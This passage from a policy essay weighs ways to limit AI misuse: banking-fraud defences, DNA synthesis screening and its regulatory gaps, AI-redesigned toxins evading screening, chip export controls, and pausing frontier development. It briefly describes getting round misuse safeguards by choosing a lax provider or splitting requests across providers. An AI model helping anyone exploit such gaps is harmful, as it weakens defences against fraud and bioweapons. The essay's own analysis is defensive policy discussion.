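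*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, offers a way to organise that preparation. They argue that controlling development and access becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it hinders good uses along with bad ones. They distinguish measures that help society avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For example, the threat of prosecution might deter the fraudster who poses as a bank. An email filter or a login that needs more than a password could stop his message from costing anyone money. If a customer still loses money, the bank can repay it.

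None of these measures depends on which model wrote the email. But they require thousands of banks and millions of customers to act, rather than a few AI companies, and the least careful are the most likely to suffer. A bank that adopts better logins protects its own customers whether or not other banks do the same, whereas the benefit of an output classifier can vanish when another company offers a similar model without one.

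Preparation is harder where the victim has little control. A woman whose neighbour makes a sexual deepfake of her cannot protect herself by installing a software update. She has to rely on the law and hope that the websites where he posts it remove it quickly.

### DNA synthesis screening

Commercial suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen for biological threats independently of the AI industry. Someone who gets a model's help with a dangerous virus still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from one of these suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a database of known threats. If a sequence matches, an expert reviews the order and the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening works the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an altered open one or no AI at all.

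Many large DNA suppliers already screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to check orders and customers, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But a malicious buyer needs only one supplier outside the group, and the members' share of capacity is little guide to how hard one is to find.

Membership also does not guarantee that screening works. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. A buyer who picked from those suppliers at random would have had a chance of over 99% of succeeding within two tries. Some suppliers may have missed the sequences, while others may have trusted the customer.

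AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten toxins most likely to work. Suppliers could install the update without waiting for anyone to change the design tools, some of which were open-source.

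Rules on screening have been weak:

- **United States.** A federal framework from 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and that deadline passed without a new version.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published guidance in October 2024 that suppliers can follow voluntarily.
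- **European Union.** In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before such a proposal becomes law.

DNA screening has the same weakness as an output classifier. If 37 of 38 suppliers caught every dangerous order and one caught none, a buyer who knew which one it was would always succeed. A buyer could also split an order among several suppliers in the hope that none would recognise its piece, just as an attacker can split requests among AI providers.

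Still, the weakness is less serious here. A buyer who didn't know which supplier was lax would have only a 1 in 38 chance of choosing it first. Otherwise, at least one supplier would refuse the order and could report a customer who had given a delivery address. Governments can also shut down a lax supplier, which stops all its future deliveries.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, could erode this advantage because, as with self-hosting, the buyer no longer sends each order to a supplier. But a manufacturer can build screening into the machine, and most laboratories still have to buy the chemicals it needs. A novice would also probably find it harder to alter the machine than to download an altered model.

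Hacking has no comparable checkpoint. An attacker needs no parts from a supplier and can copy a finished exploit as easily as a set of model weights, so defenders have to fix the target systems one at a time.

### Keeping capable models scarce

Governments could instead try to keep the number of capable developers small, so that existing safeguards keep working. Restricting chips is the most promising way to do this, because very few companies can make the best ones. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He also expects chip controls to reduce misuse indirectly by slowing developers outside American jurisdiction.

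Controls on new chips require cooperation from only a handful of chipmakers and equipment suppliers, far fewer companies than a duty on every host or DNA company would involve. But they also require customs officers to catch smugglers and foreign governments to stop companies from renting out restricted machines. Amodei himself describes the smuggling as rampant. The controls also can't stop someone from running a published model on older hardware.

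Restrictions also concentrate power, and their supporters rarely explain who would restrain the companies and officials who gain it. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. No government could do this to a model that people had already downloaded, so users outside the United States have good reason to want an alternative that the US government cannot withdraw. The open letter's signatories warn that restrictions would also drive innovation overseas, where American rules would have even less effect.

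Slowing only the leading companies could backfire. Late in July, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development, according to Axios. If the leaders paused for three months while open-weight developers continued, a six-month lead would shrink to three months. Defenders would face a less capable frontier, but they would have half as long to prepare before anyone could download a model that matched it. A pause that included the followers would avoid shortening the lead, but it would need the same agreement with China that Amodei wants for safety testing.
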